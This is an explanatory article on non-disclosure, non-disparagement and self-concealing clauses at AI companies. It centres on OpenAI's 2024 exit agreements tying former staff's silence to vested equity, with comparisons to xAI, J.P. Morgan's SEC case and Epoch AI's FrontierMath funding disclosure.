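# Non-disclosure agreements that hide their own existence, and accountability in AI companies

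## What AI company staff agree not to say

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), or confidentiality agreement, is a contract, or part of one, that forbids the signer from sharing specified information. Companies in many industries use them, including AI companies. Some AI companies have also had staff promise never to criticise them, and some of those agreements barred the signer from revealing the agreement's terms or even its existence. The agreement that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff contained a version of all three promises.

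People outside AI companies have a stake in what staff agree not to say, because staff know things the public can't find out. Until a model is on sale, only the developer's staff and the few outsiders they invite can see how it behaves and which tests it fails. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, described "systemic opacity" in the industry. It listed safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information, and argued that clear protection for whistleblowers could reveal more information than developers choose to publish.

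### Three promises

Ruth, a hypothetical employee, tested models before release at an AI company and has just left. She might say three things in public. The first is a test result, that an unreleased model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 14 of 200 trials. The second is her opinion that the company's published safety policy is too weak. The third is "I signed something," her answer when a reporter asks why she has been so quiet.

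A confidentiality agreement forbids Ruth to reveal the test result, because it is unpublished information that she learned at work. The same would be true of a flattering result. The safety policy is on the company's website, so the agreement does not stop her from criticizing it, as long as she uses no internal information.

To stop Ruth criticising the policy, the company needs a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. The Federation of American Scientists quotes one from the odd-jobs company TaskRabbit, which bars staff from disclosing information that might "disparage the Company" or its officers, investors and others in a way likely to harm them. Wording like this restricts criticism based on the harm it is likely to do, so it does not help Ruth that hers is fair or that every fact in it is public. The clause would probably cover the test result too, since 14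 failures make the company look bad. Such clauses are often written to last indefinitely.

On an ordinary reading, Ruth breaks neither promise by saying "I signed something." A self-concealing clause forbids her to say even that, so she has to dodge the reporter's question or mislead. Without the clause, she can say that she has promised not to criticise her old employer, and the reporter will know not to take her silence for approval. A broad version of the clause covers the fact that she signed. A narrow version covers only the terms of the agreement, such as the size of a payment, and may let her admit that she signed.

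The law protects some disclosures, including certain reports to government agencies, even if a contract forbids them. It usually doesn't give speeches or newspaper interviews the same protection.

Newspapers often use "NDA" for any promise of silence, and Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) uses it to cover both non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. A survey that counts people with "an NDA" may therefore be a poor measure of how many have given up the right to criticise.

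### Neighbouring areas of law

Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, and it applies whether or not a person has signed anything. Ruth's test result is true and her view of the policy is an opinion, so neither would normally be defamatory. In *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, Shen (2024), a lawyer, argues that non-disparagement clauses too often stop people from speaking truthfully about a workplace, while defamation law already offers a remedy against outright lies.

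Trade-secret law also works without a contract. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer, alleging breach of a confidentiality agreement and theft of trade secrets as separate claims (*Complaint*, 2025). A confidentiality agreement can cover more information than trade-secret law does. Ruth's 14 failures might be worth nothing to a competitor, and so might not qualify as a trade secret, but they would still be confidential information under a typical agreement.

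A non-compete clause restricts where people can work but not what they can say. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) found in *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* that about 18% of people in the US labour force had one. California, where many AI companies have offices, has long restricted such clauses by statute. The engineer whom xAI sued had accepted a job at OpenAI, a direct competitor, but none of the four claims in the lawsuit was for breaking a non-compete.

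### When the employee signs

xAI requires every employee to sign an agreement that defines confidential information as "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company. This includes source code, designs, know-how and any other non-public information that a competitor could use against xAI. An unpublished safety test could easily fit this definition. The duty of confidentiality continues after the employee leaves.

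Non-disclosure agreements are common. The economics paper *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* reports that about 57% of US employees definitely or probably had an NDA in 2017, and that 88% of firms used them for at least some staff. Above the Law (2025) reported on a newer survey of nearly 2,000 people, in which about 45% of US workers said they had one. Some of the gap may exist because the older figure includes employees who only "probably" had an NDA, as people do not always remember what they signed on their first day.

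The equity documents come next. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or share-like rights, which usually vest, meaning that employees earn them in stages by staying. Suppose Ruth was granted 4,000 shares, with 1,000 vesting each year, and she left after three years. She has earned 3,000 shares under her pay contract, and the other 1,000 lapse.

Some terms of an equity grant concern what employees do after they leave. HR Policy Association's *Non-Competes & Restrictive Covenants Survey Results* (2023) reports on a survey of 128 employers. In it, 83% of respondents said that breaching a confidentiality agreement could trigger a forfeiture clause, under which the employee loses an award or benefit, and 51% said the same of disparaging the company. More than half of the employers that used forfeiture clauses applied them to everyone who received equity. The survey covered employers in general,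 so it doesn't show what AI companies write into their grants, but it does show that tying equity to silence was already familiar in corporate pay.

The last document is the exit agreement. A company may offer an employee who loses her job severance pay, money she has not already earned, in exchange for signing a general release, which gives up her legal claims against the company. The release often comes with a non-disparagement clause. BenefitsPRO (2018) reported a survey of 350 senior personnel executives in which 92% said they required a release in return for severance. If Ruth turned down such an offer, she would lose the money but keep her legal claims and her freedom to criticise the company, although the confidentiality agreement from her first day would still apply.

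Someone who resigns without severance may have much less to sign. At xAI, a departing employee in this position certifies that they have searched for and returned all company documents and deleted any copies. A company that wants a new promise from this person has to offer or withhold something other than severance. OpenAI used vested equity in its exit agreement.

### Equity that the holder cannot yet sell

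Ruth's 3,000 shares might be worth $300,000 at the price investors paid in the last funding round, but if the company is private, she cannot sell them freely. OpenAI (2025) states that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. Anthropic (2026) published a similar notice in February 2026, when it was still private, saying that it would not recognize sales its board had not approved. Until Ruth is allowed to sell, she cannot turn her shares into cash, but she may still owe tax on them. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) notes that this can happen to staff at private companies.

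Staff usually cash out through a tender offer, in which the company arranges for them, and often for former staff, to sell some of their equity to investors or back to the company. Wilson writes that by June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic, a younger company, held its first buyback in May 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion more in equity from current and former employees, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

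The company decides when a tender offer happens, and its consent rules give it a say over who sells. xAI arranged for its engineer to sell shares worth more than $4.7 million in June 2025. When he asked to sell more, it arranged a further $2.2 million, which it says it did because it valued his contributions and wanted to keep him. A company with this discretion can also refuse to arrange a sale. One participant in an online discussion of non-disparagement agreements, which Ruby published on the forum LessWrong, claimed that private companies do block sales by people they dislike, and called this a strong reason not to make an enemy of a start-up where one used to work. The commenter named no cases, but a former employee may worry about being blocked even if she has not seen it happen to anyone else.

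A stock market listing loosens this hold. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined stake of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though the real distribution is surely very uneven. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes a schedule that lets employees sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must fix their sales in advance under a written plan. But employees can read these dates and rules, and they now have a public market to sell on when the rules allow it. OpenAI's staff were still waiting for a listing when the company ran its August buyback.

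### Why companies ask for these promises

The case for confidentiality is strong because much of what a company knows is in the heads of employees who may leave. Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi (2021), in *Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants*, treat NDAs as one of several contract terms that slow the spread of such knowledge to competitors. In its lawsuit, xAI argued that trade secrets protect nearly everything it develops, including training data, tuning methods and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also said that an advanced model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. xAI had an interest in making this argument, but a competitor that learns which training method worked does save the cost of finding out.

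Signed agreements also help in court, because of the rule about reasonable measures. The law firm Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI, in a separate suit against OpenAI, attached its employees' confidentiality agreements to its complaint, which strengthened its showing that it had taken such measures. A company that trusts its staff to keep quiet can also tell them more. Mint gives a similar reason for Anthropic's limits on share sales, which it says let executives discuss sensitive business information with employees more openly.

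The argument for non-disparagement agreements is that they help end a relationship cleanly. Lincoln Quirk, a founder of the mobile-money company Wave, defended the practice in the exchange that prompted Ruby's discussion. Wave paid fairly generous severance to people it dismissed or laid off, on condition that they did not speak badly of the company, and most preferred to sign. As far as Quirk knew, Wave did not ask this of people who resigned without severance. Quirk thought the clause had prevented some unfair attacks. It may have, but a founder is poorly placed to judge which attacks on the company are unfair, and the clause would have prevented fair ones too.

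Another participant compared the arrangement to a bad break-up, after which both sides agree not to bad-mouth each other and get on with their lives. This works better if both sides are bound. In Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023), Amy Spurling, a software executive with long experience in personnel work, advises employees to ask for a mutual clause. Shen doubts that such a clause helps much, since a former employee will rarely learn what the company says about her in private, let alone prove it.

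Courts have some sympathy for the employer's side. Linklaters' *NDAs* describes an English case in which five employees had settled complaints about an executive and promised to keep quiet. The Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from reporting details. It gave weight to how such settlements help avoid litigation, particularly where the employees had independent legal advice and could still report crimes to the police.

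It is harder to say how common non-disparagement clauses are than how common NDAs are. Spurling had never seen a release agreement without a non-disparagement clause. Since 92% of employers require a release, this would put the clause in the great majority of US severance deals, but it is one practitioner's experience. Firmer numbers exist for chief executives. In *2026 Study of CEO Employment Agreements*, Kalfen (2026) examined 95 chief executives' contracts at large US companies and found a non-disparagement clause in 63% of them, usually with no end date, and non-disclosure terms in 94%. Chief executives have lawyers and bargaining power that a test engineer lacks, so their contracts are only a rough guide to Ruth's.

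Companies rarely sue ordinary workers over these clauses. Omar Ochoa, a lawyer who represents employees, told Fortune that monitoring and litigation are often not worth the cost, so the agreement works mainly as a deterrent.

Secrecy about the agreement has an ordinary use too. Settlements commonly keep the sum confidential, and an employer has an obvious interest in keeping the next person to leave from learning what the last one got. That explains why Ruth might have to keep a figure to herself, but not why she could not say "I signed something". A commenter in Ruby's discussion gave a blunter reason for that, which was that telling people one has signed a non-disparagement clause is often as bad for the company's reputation as giving the details. Ruth's admission would be useful to the reporter but not to a competitor.

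## Clauses that hide the agreement itself

Whether Ruth can tell the reporter "I signed something" depends on which facts about her exit agreement she has promised to hide. Suppose the company paid her $40,000 in severance in exchange for a promise not to criticise it. She might reveal the payment, the promise, or only the fact that she signed an agreement. The table shows what she can say under three versions of the clause.

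| What the clause hides | "I signed an exit agreement" | "I promised not to criticise them" | "They paid me $40,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| All the terms | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The existence and the terms | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the first version lets Ruth warn the reporter that she is not free to criticise the company. The other two are self-concealing clauses.

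Hiding an agreement's existence often adds little to hiding its terms. Most US employers that pay severance want a release in return, so the reporter would learn almost nothing about Ruth in particular from hearing that she had signed an exit agreement. Her promise not to criticise the company is one of the terms, so a clause that covers the terms already hides it. Secrecy about existence matters more when the agreement is unusual. If Ruth had settled a complaint about a manager, knowing there was a settlement would suggest that something had gone wrong.

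### What OpenAI's wording covers

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from ever criticising the company, and that even acknowledging the NDA's existence would violate it. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on a blog, and many readers took it to mean that the whole document was secret.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than that. The signer must keep "the terms and monetary settlement amount of this Agreement completely confidential" forever, but the clause does not mention the agreement's existence. Another paragraph requires anyone interpreting the contract to follow the plain meaning of its words, and by that reading a signer could have said, "I signed a general release when I left."

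The Vox report was still right about the part that matters, if "the NDA" means the promises of silence. These were a few paragraphs inside the general release, next to the non-disparagement clause. Because they are terms of the agreement, a signer who acknowledged them would have disclosed what it contained. The report's claim is too strong if "the NDA" means the whole release.

A cautious signer also had some reason to think that the release itself was secret. The confidentiality paragraph has an exception for "disclosing this Agreement or its terms" when the law requires it, which could suggest that the ban covered both the agreement and its terms. Lawyers often draft exceptions more widely than they need to, and "disclosing this Agreement" may only mean handing over a copy, but a worried reader could easily conclude that even the agreement's existence was secret.

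The same reader would also worry about a clause two paragraphs later, where the signer promises not to disclose OpenAI's proprietary information "or anything relating to it". The examples of proprietary information include "contract provisions", and the fact that a contract exists relates to its provisions. The paragraph concerns confidential information that the employee came across while working at OpenAI, and it seems aimed at business contracts, so this reading is a stretch, but it is not absurd.

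Courts often resolve an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, which here would have helped the employee. OpenAI tried to exclude that rule by requiring that the agreement be read "not strictly for or against any of the Parties". Disputes would go to a private arbitrator, so a signer was unlikely to find a public ruling on what the words meant. A signer found in breach could lose the equity that the agreement let them keep and have to pay OpenAI's legal fees. The narrow reading is the better one, but few people would risk their equity on it just to tell a reporter that they had signed a release.

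*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, invited former staff to state publicly whether they had promised not to criticise the company. One person who had worked there in 2017 replied that OpenAI had recently sent an email waiving only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. The person wanted to announce this, but noticed that the promise not to reveal the agreement was still in force. Before saying anything publicly, they wrote back to the personnel department for permission, and got it.

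The former employee wondered whether this had been pedantic. It wasn't, even on the narrow reading, because "OpenAI has freed me from my non-disparagement clause" reveals that there was such a clause. If a company waives the promise not to criticise but leaves the secrecy in place, its former staff can be free to criticise it but still barred from revealing that it released them.

### J.P. Morgan's wording

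One bank's contract had a clause that clearly covered the agreement's own existence. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission or SEC (2024), quoted the clause in a January 2024 order against J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage and investment-advice business. The firm typically asked clients, not employees, to sign the release containing it when they received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. At least 362 clients had signed since 2020, for amounts from about $1,000 to $165,000.

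The release required them to keep the agreement confidential and not to disclose anything about the account, including "the existence or terms of this Agreement". It named media statements and social media as examples of forbidden disclosure. Under this wording, Ruth could not make any of the three statements in the table.

The clause let clients answer questions from the SEC and other authorities but not contact the SEC on their own initiative, which violated SEC Rule 21F-17(a). The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency about a possible breach of securities law. The SEC found that J.P. Morgan had wilfully broken the rule from March 2020 to July 2023. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. It accepted a censure, an order not to break the rule again, and a penalty of $18 million, or roughly $50,000 for each of the 362 known signers.

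The permission to answer an agency's questions is nearly useless when the agreement itself is secret. An agency can only question people it knows about, and these clients had promised not to tell anyone that the agreements existed. In some cases the firm had reported the dispute to FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. The SEC did not count this in the firm's favor, because the client still could not come forward.

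However, the SEC did not object to secrecy about an agreement's existence as such. After SEC staff raised the problem, J.P. Morgan added language telling clients that they could disclose information to any government authority, and it wrote to people who had signed the old version. The SEC considered these steps when it accepted the settlement, and its order does not require the firm to delete the words about the agreement's existence. Nothing in the case would prevent a company from keeping an agreement secret from newspapers, friends or the public.

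The order concerned bank clients, but Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, also warned firms against such provisions "in your employment contracts, settlement agreements or elsewhere" (SEC, *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*, 2024).

### Whom the signer can tell

Suppose Ruth had signed OpenAI's version. She could show it to her lawyer, tax adviser and accountant. She could also tell her immediate family, which the agreement limits to a spouse or domestic partner, parents and children. She could not tell her sister or her closest friend. She would have to warn everyone she told that the agreement was confidential. If her father then mentioned its terms to a neighbour, that would count as an indirect disclosure by Ruth, and she would be liable for it.

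A new employer is not on the list either. This is awkward if the new job involves judging AI companies. The LessWrong post named several former OpenAI staff who had gone on to work in safety testing or government policy. One commenter there gave the example of a hypothetical policy expert, Alice, who still owns OpenAI equity. Alice can disclose the equity as a conflict of interest but not the promises she made in order to keep it, although anyone relying on her work would want to know about both. On the narrow reading of the clause, Ruth could at least tell an employer that she had signed an exit agreement whose terms she could not discuss, and a careful employer would probably guess what they were.

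The agreement gave employees more freedom to approach regulators than its confidentiality paragraph suggests. That paragraph allows disclosures required by law and preserves certain rights that an employee cannot sign away, but it contains no general permission to approach a regulator. The permission appears five paragraphs earlier, in a passage about legal claims, which states that nothing in the agreement prevents the employee from filing charges with a state or federal agency or giving information in its investigations. OpenAI's signers were therefore freer to approach regulators than J.P. Morgan's clients, provided they read and remembered that passage. "State or federal" covers only American agencies, so a signer who wanted to speak to the European Union's AI Office would have needed some other protection.

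A reporter might ask Ruth directly whether she promised not to criticise the company. "No comment" is hard to see as a breach under either company's wording, because it reveals none of the terms and people decline to talk to reporters for all kinds of reasons. "I'm not able to answer that" is riskier, because it hints at an obligation, and OpenAI's clause forbids indirect as well as direct disclosure. If Ruth says it with a meaningful look, she has more or less told the reporter about the promise. An arbitrator might agree, though a company would look foolish bringing the case.

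Neither clause requires Ruth to deny that the agreement exists. She can keep a term confidential by saying nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who was not a lawyer, thought a company might be able to write a contract that did require a denial. The US government has much less power to compel speech than to forbid it, but the commenter knew of no similar limit on private contracts. The commenter thought a court might still throw out a promise to tell a known falsehood as contrary to public policy, and found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie.

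In conversation, it is sometimes hard to keep a secret without lying. If a former colleague asks Ruth over dinner whether she had to sign anything, refusing to answer suggests that she did. The contract therefore gives her a reason to lie, even though it doesn't require her to.

### Secrecy that a court can review

Governments also forbid people to reveal that they must stay silent. The LessWrong post compared OpenAI's clause with the secrecy that US intelligence agencies impose on phone companies when demanding customers' data. The best-known American example is the national security letter, which the FBI can send to a phone company or a bank to obtain customer records without a judge's approval. If a senior official certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as endangering national security or someone's life, the company may not reveal that it received the letter.

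The company can tell a lawyer and the staff who must gather the records, and it can make the government go to court to justify the gag. Since 2015 federal law has also let companies publish, in broad bands such as 0 to 499, how many letters they receive. This lets the public learn something about the scale of the secrecy, even when a particular letter stays hidden.

In England a court can grant a super-injunction, which forbids people to publish certain private or confidential information and also to reveal that the order exists. The Ministry of Defence obtained one in September 2023, after a leak of personal details about thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. News organisations that knew about the leak could not report the order, but they could argue against it in closed hearings. A judge ruled in May 2024 that it should be lifted, but the Court of Appeal reversed that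 ruling, and the order stayed in place until July 2025. It kept the matter from the public and most of Parliament for almost two years, though judges had to keep asking whether the secrecy was necessary.

OpenAI could put the clause in its exit agreement without a judge's approval or a stated reason. The clause had no end date, and OpenAI, which benefited from the secrecy, decided whether to lift it. In a dispute, an arbitrator would have started with what the signer had promised, rather than whether the secrecy was necessary.

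In fairness to OpenAI, its staff signed a contract, while the recipient of a gag order has no choice. People who defy a court order can also go to prison, whereas a former employee who breaks a contract risks money. But the staff's choice may not have been entirely free, given what they stood to lose by refusing.

Another commenter pointed to an Australian law that forbids disclosing the "existence or non-existence" of certain warrants, so even someone who has never received one cannot say so. A company has no such power over people who never signed its contract. Former OpenAI staff who had refused the exit agreement, or had never received it, were always free to say so in canary statements.

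### OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI

Organisations accept secrecy terms too. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, launched FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored a little over 25%. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Epoch figures cited in Fortune (2025). The public learned only on the day of the o3 announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

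Fortune wrote that OpenAI had apparently instructed Epoch not to tell anyone. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch's fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, describes a narrower restriction, under which Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it about six weeks after the launch, shortly before the o3 announcement.

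Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that Epoch had told only the contributors who asked. The contract kept Epoch from naming OpenAI to the others, but it allowed Epoch to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and that alone might have led some to decline the work.

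Epoch was also slow to explain what OpenAI had received for its money. When Epoch named OpenAI in December, it did not say that OpenAI owned the 300 problems OpenAI had commissioned and had access to the solutions. Epoch disclosed this in January 2025, while it was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. For a month, people could know that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that it had access to the answers to a test on which it had just announced a record score. Epoch does not blame the contract for this part of the delay.

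Epoch's restriction does not fit neatly into Ruth's table. Epoch could reveal that it had a sponsor and what sort of company the sponsor was, but not the sponsor's name. If Ruth had signed a similar term, she could have said "I made a promise to an AI company" without saying which one. The term was also temporary in practice, though OpenAI controlled when it ended. It ended just as OpenAI had a good result to announce, whether or not the company planned it that way.

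Epoch changed its practice afterwards. In January 2025 it promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. By June it had also pledged to name the funders clearly whenever it released a benchmark, and to keep ownership of any benchmarks it developed in future. Sevilla wrote then that Epoch was considering whether to test AI companies' models before release, but worried that NDAs would prevent it from sharing what it learned.

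Later pages on Epoch's site suggest that it has kept to this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* repeats the notice after a major update in June 2026. The older page also states that xAI paid Epoch and supplied computing credits for a test of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, but that Epoch "signed no NDA". Epoch published the model's score of 2% on the hardest problems.

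OpenAI has kept hiring Epoch under the new rules. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two more projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the FrontierMath data, though it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. These entries show that OpenAI could commission this kind of work without hiding its name.

An organisation can also sign an NDA and be open about it. The AI safety research group FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it may sign NDAs when it consults for AI developers, and that it often cannot comment on this work as a result. It has turned down contracts that would restrict its right to publish non-confidential insights, and it promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for commercial developers. This protects its clients' secrets while letting readers know that a contract may be the reason FAR.AI has not commented on a company.

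## How OpenAI tied silence to equity already earned

OpenAI gave departing staff a strong reason to promise silence, even when it paid them no severance. Under the company's documents, they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed the exit agreement within 60 days. According to Vox, most of the people asked to sign did so.

### Profit participation units

Until late 2025, OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs). A PPU was a capped claim on the company's future profits rather than a share in the company, and it vested much like shares do. The caps and the sizes of individual grants are not public, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026).

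For many employees, the units were worth more than their salary. Vox reported in May 2024, when OpenAI was valued at about $80 billion, that staff tended to think of vested units like wages already in the bank. But they could sell them only in tender offers that OpenAI organised.

A separate holding company managed the staff's equity. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous compilation of court records, identifies it as Aestas, LLC. Most employees probably had little reason to think about this company while they worked at OpenAI. But when one of them left and questioned OpenAI's right to cancel vested units, OpenAI cited the holding company's founding documents as its authority.

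OpenAI has since dropped PPUs. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the limit on payouts and gave current and former employees about 26% of the new company, and in January 2026 OpenAI began granting ordinary stock units instead. By the end of March 2026 its valuation was $852 billion. Each person's holding grew less than the tenfold rise in valuation, because new investors receive a share of the company in every funding round, but anyone who had forfeited units in 2024 would probably have lost far more than the units were worth at the time.

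### From the joining papers to the exit agreement

New employees signed paperwork setting out the terms of their PPUs. One line required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel their vested units, which they had already earned. Employees who left lost their unvested units whether or not they signed, which is normal.

Few staff seem to have given the line much thought, probably because a general release ordinarily gives up only legal claims, and someone leaving on good terms seldom has any worth keeping.

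Employees next saw the rule in a letter they received when they left. It said that anyone with vested units must "sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The agreement OpenAI then asked them to sign waived claims, but it also contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause and the secrecy terms. It restricted signers from recruiting OpenAI's staff and interfering with its business, and made them liable for damages if they broke it.

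In return, the signer could keep the vested units. The contract called this the "consideration", the legal term for what one side gives in exchange for the other's promise.

Suppose Ruth had resigned from OpenAI on 1 March with vested units worth $300,000. The 60-day rule would have given her until 30 April to sign a release, but her actual deadline might have been 8 March, because the exit documents in two cases that Vox reviewed expired after seven days. When one former employee asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity." The representative added that this was true for everyone and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

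The 60-day rule did not require the shorter deadline. On 9 March Ruth would still have had more than seven weeks to save her units by signing, if OpenAI was willing to send her the papers again. OpenAI did send new papers to at least one person who turned down the first set, but the emails gave Ruth no reason to expect that.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024 after he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership," he told Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story. He said he had joined with substantial hope that the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

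He refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose his units, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later put their value at roughly $1.7 million. His ordinary duty of confidentiality still applied, so refusing preserved only his right to criticise OpenAI without revealing its secrets.

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that departing staff could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign the agreement, or if they signed and then broke it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned the same week. After the story appeared, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied that the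 statement "reflects reality".

The company put this in writing six days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message in which OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his units under that assurance.

Staff had to decide whether to sign after receiving letters and emails that said their equity was at risk. Anyone who signed because of those messages gave up the right to criticise OpenAI, whether or not the company would have carried out the threat. Nobody is known to have lost vested units for refusing, but that is a weak defence of the agreement. Kokotajlo could have learned that the threat was empty only by refusing and waiting to see what happened.

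### The threat to block sales

Another former employee refused the first agreement that OpenAI sent and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers, which Vox described in a second report on 22 May. These no longer relied on cancelling his units. Instead, OpenAI warned that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other sales that the company arranged.

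This had nearly the same effect, since Ruth could not have spent her $300,000 before a stock market listing that might never come. According to Wilson, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June 2026. Most of that came from OpenAI's share sales, which a former employee under such a ban could not have taken part in.

The day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." Barring former employees from every sale also fits awkwardly with that assurance, though it would not literally break it, since they would keep their units.

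Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been "eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This addressed former employees who had moved to a competitor, but the threat concerned those who had refused to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

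The holding company's documents gave OpenAI the power to carry out its threat against vested equity. They let OpenAI alone decide who could take part in a tender offer. Another clause let it reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". Former staff told Vox that these clauses made it hard to relax when OpenAI backed away from one threat, because it could still use others.

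### What the executives knew

Altman apologized in a post on 18 May 2024. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and called this one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running the company. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff more detail in a message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

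Vox's second report set these statements beside documents with the executives' signatures on them.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to departing staff | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Staff keep vested units only if they sign a release within 60 days |
| Exit agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The signer promises silence and keeps the vested units in return |
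| Holding company's founding documents, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman | Units vanish without a release in 60 days; the company decides who may sell |

The letter is the most awkward of these for the company. It was addressed to individual employees and stated the 60-day condition plainly, so anyone who read it would have understood that vested equity was at stake. Kwon, a former general counsel of OpenAI, was better placed than most executives to notice this. The personnel department may have added his signature to a standard form without showing him each letter, but in that case he let his signature be used on a threat without checking what it was.

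Altman's signature is weaker evidence, because chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare, and these clauses were a small part of this one. The date offers some support for an innocent explanation. Ithildin lists several holding companies that OpenAI set up or converted in the first months of 2023, including the one for staff equity, which had previously been a limited partnership. If the equity provision dated from 2019, as Kwon wrote, the lawyers may have copied it into the new paperwork and given it all to Altman to sign, though nobody has shown that this happened.

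It also depends on what Altman meant by "this". The founding documents show that he approved OpenAI's power to cancel vested units, whether or not he read the clause, but not that he knew the personnel department was using that power to get people to promise silence. Knowing about that use is the more serious charge, and the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statement contradicted the documents. Kwon responded to the report by saying that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us" and had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible.

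If the team caught the provision about a month before Kwon's message, it did so around the time that Kokotajlo left. OpenAI wrote to former staff to lift most of the non-disparagement clauses only on 23 May, after two critical articles. A short email telling people that their equity was safe would not have taken a month, even though OpenAI may well have been preparing a correction in the meantime and legal documents take time to change.

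### Later testimony

In April 2025, Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, gave a fuller account of Altman's denial. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked the court to consider a brief on the subject. Markov attached a three-page declaration. Futurism summarises his account of an all-staff meeting at which Altman said he had not known about the clause. Soon after the meeting, Vox published the documents with Altman's signature.

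Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and concluded that he had lied to the staff about how much he knew of the clause and what part he had played in it. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. OpenAI instead defended its restructuring plans and mentioned that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic.

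The reference to Anthropic was presumably a hint about motive, but Markov's financial interest lay with OpenAI. He told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, and that he could lose a lot if Musk won. His declaration adds little new evidence of what Altman knew. Markov can testify that Altman denied knowledge in front of the staff, but his conclusion that the denial was a lie depends on documents that Vox had already published.

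The judge rejected the brief, saying that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions she then had to decide. She made no finding about whether Markov was right.

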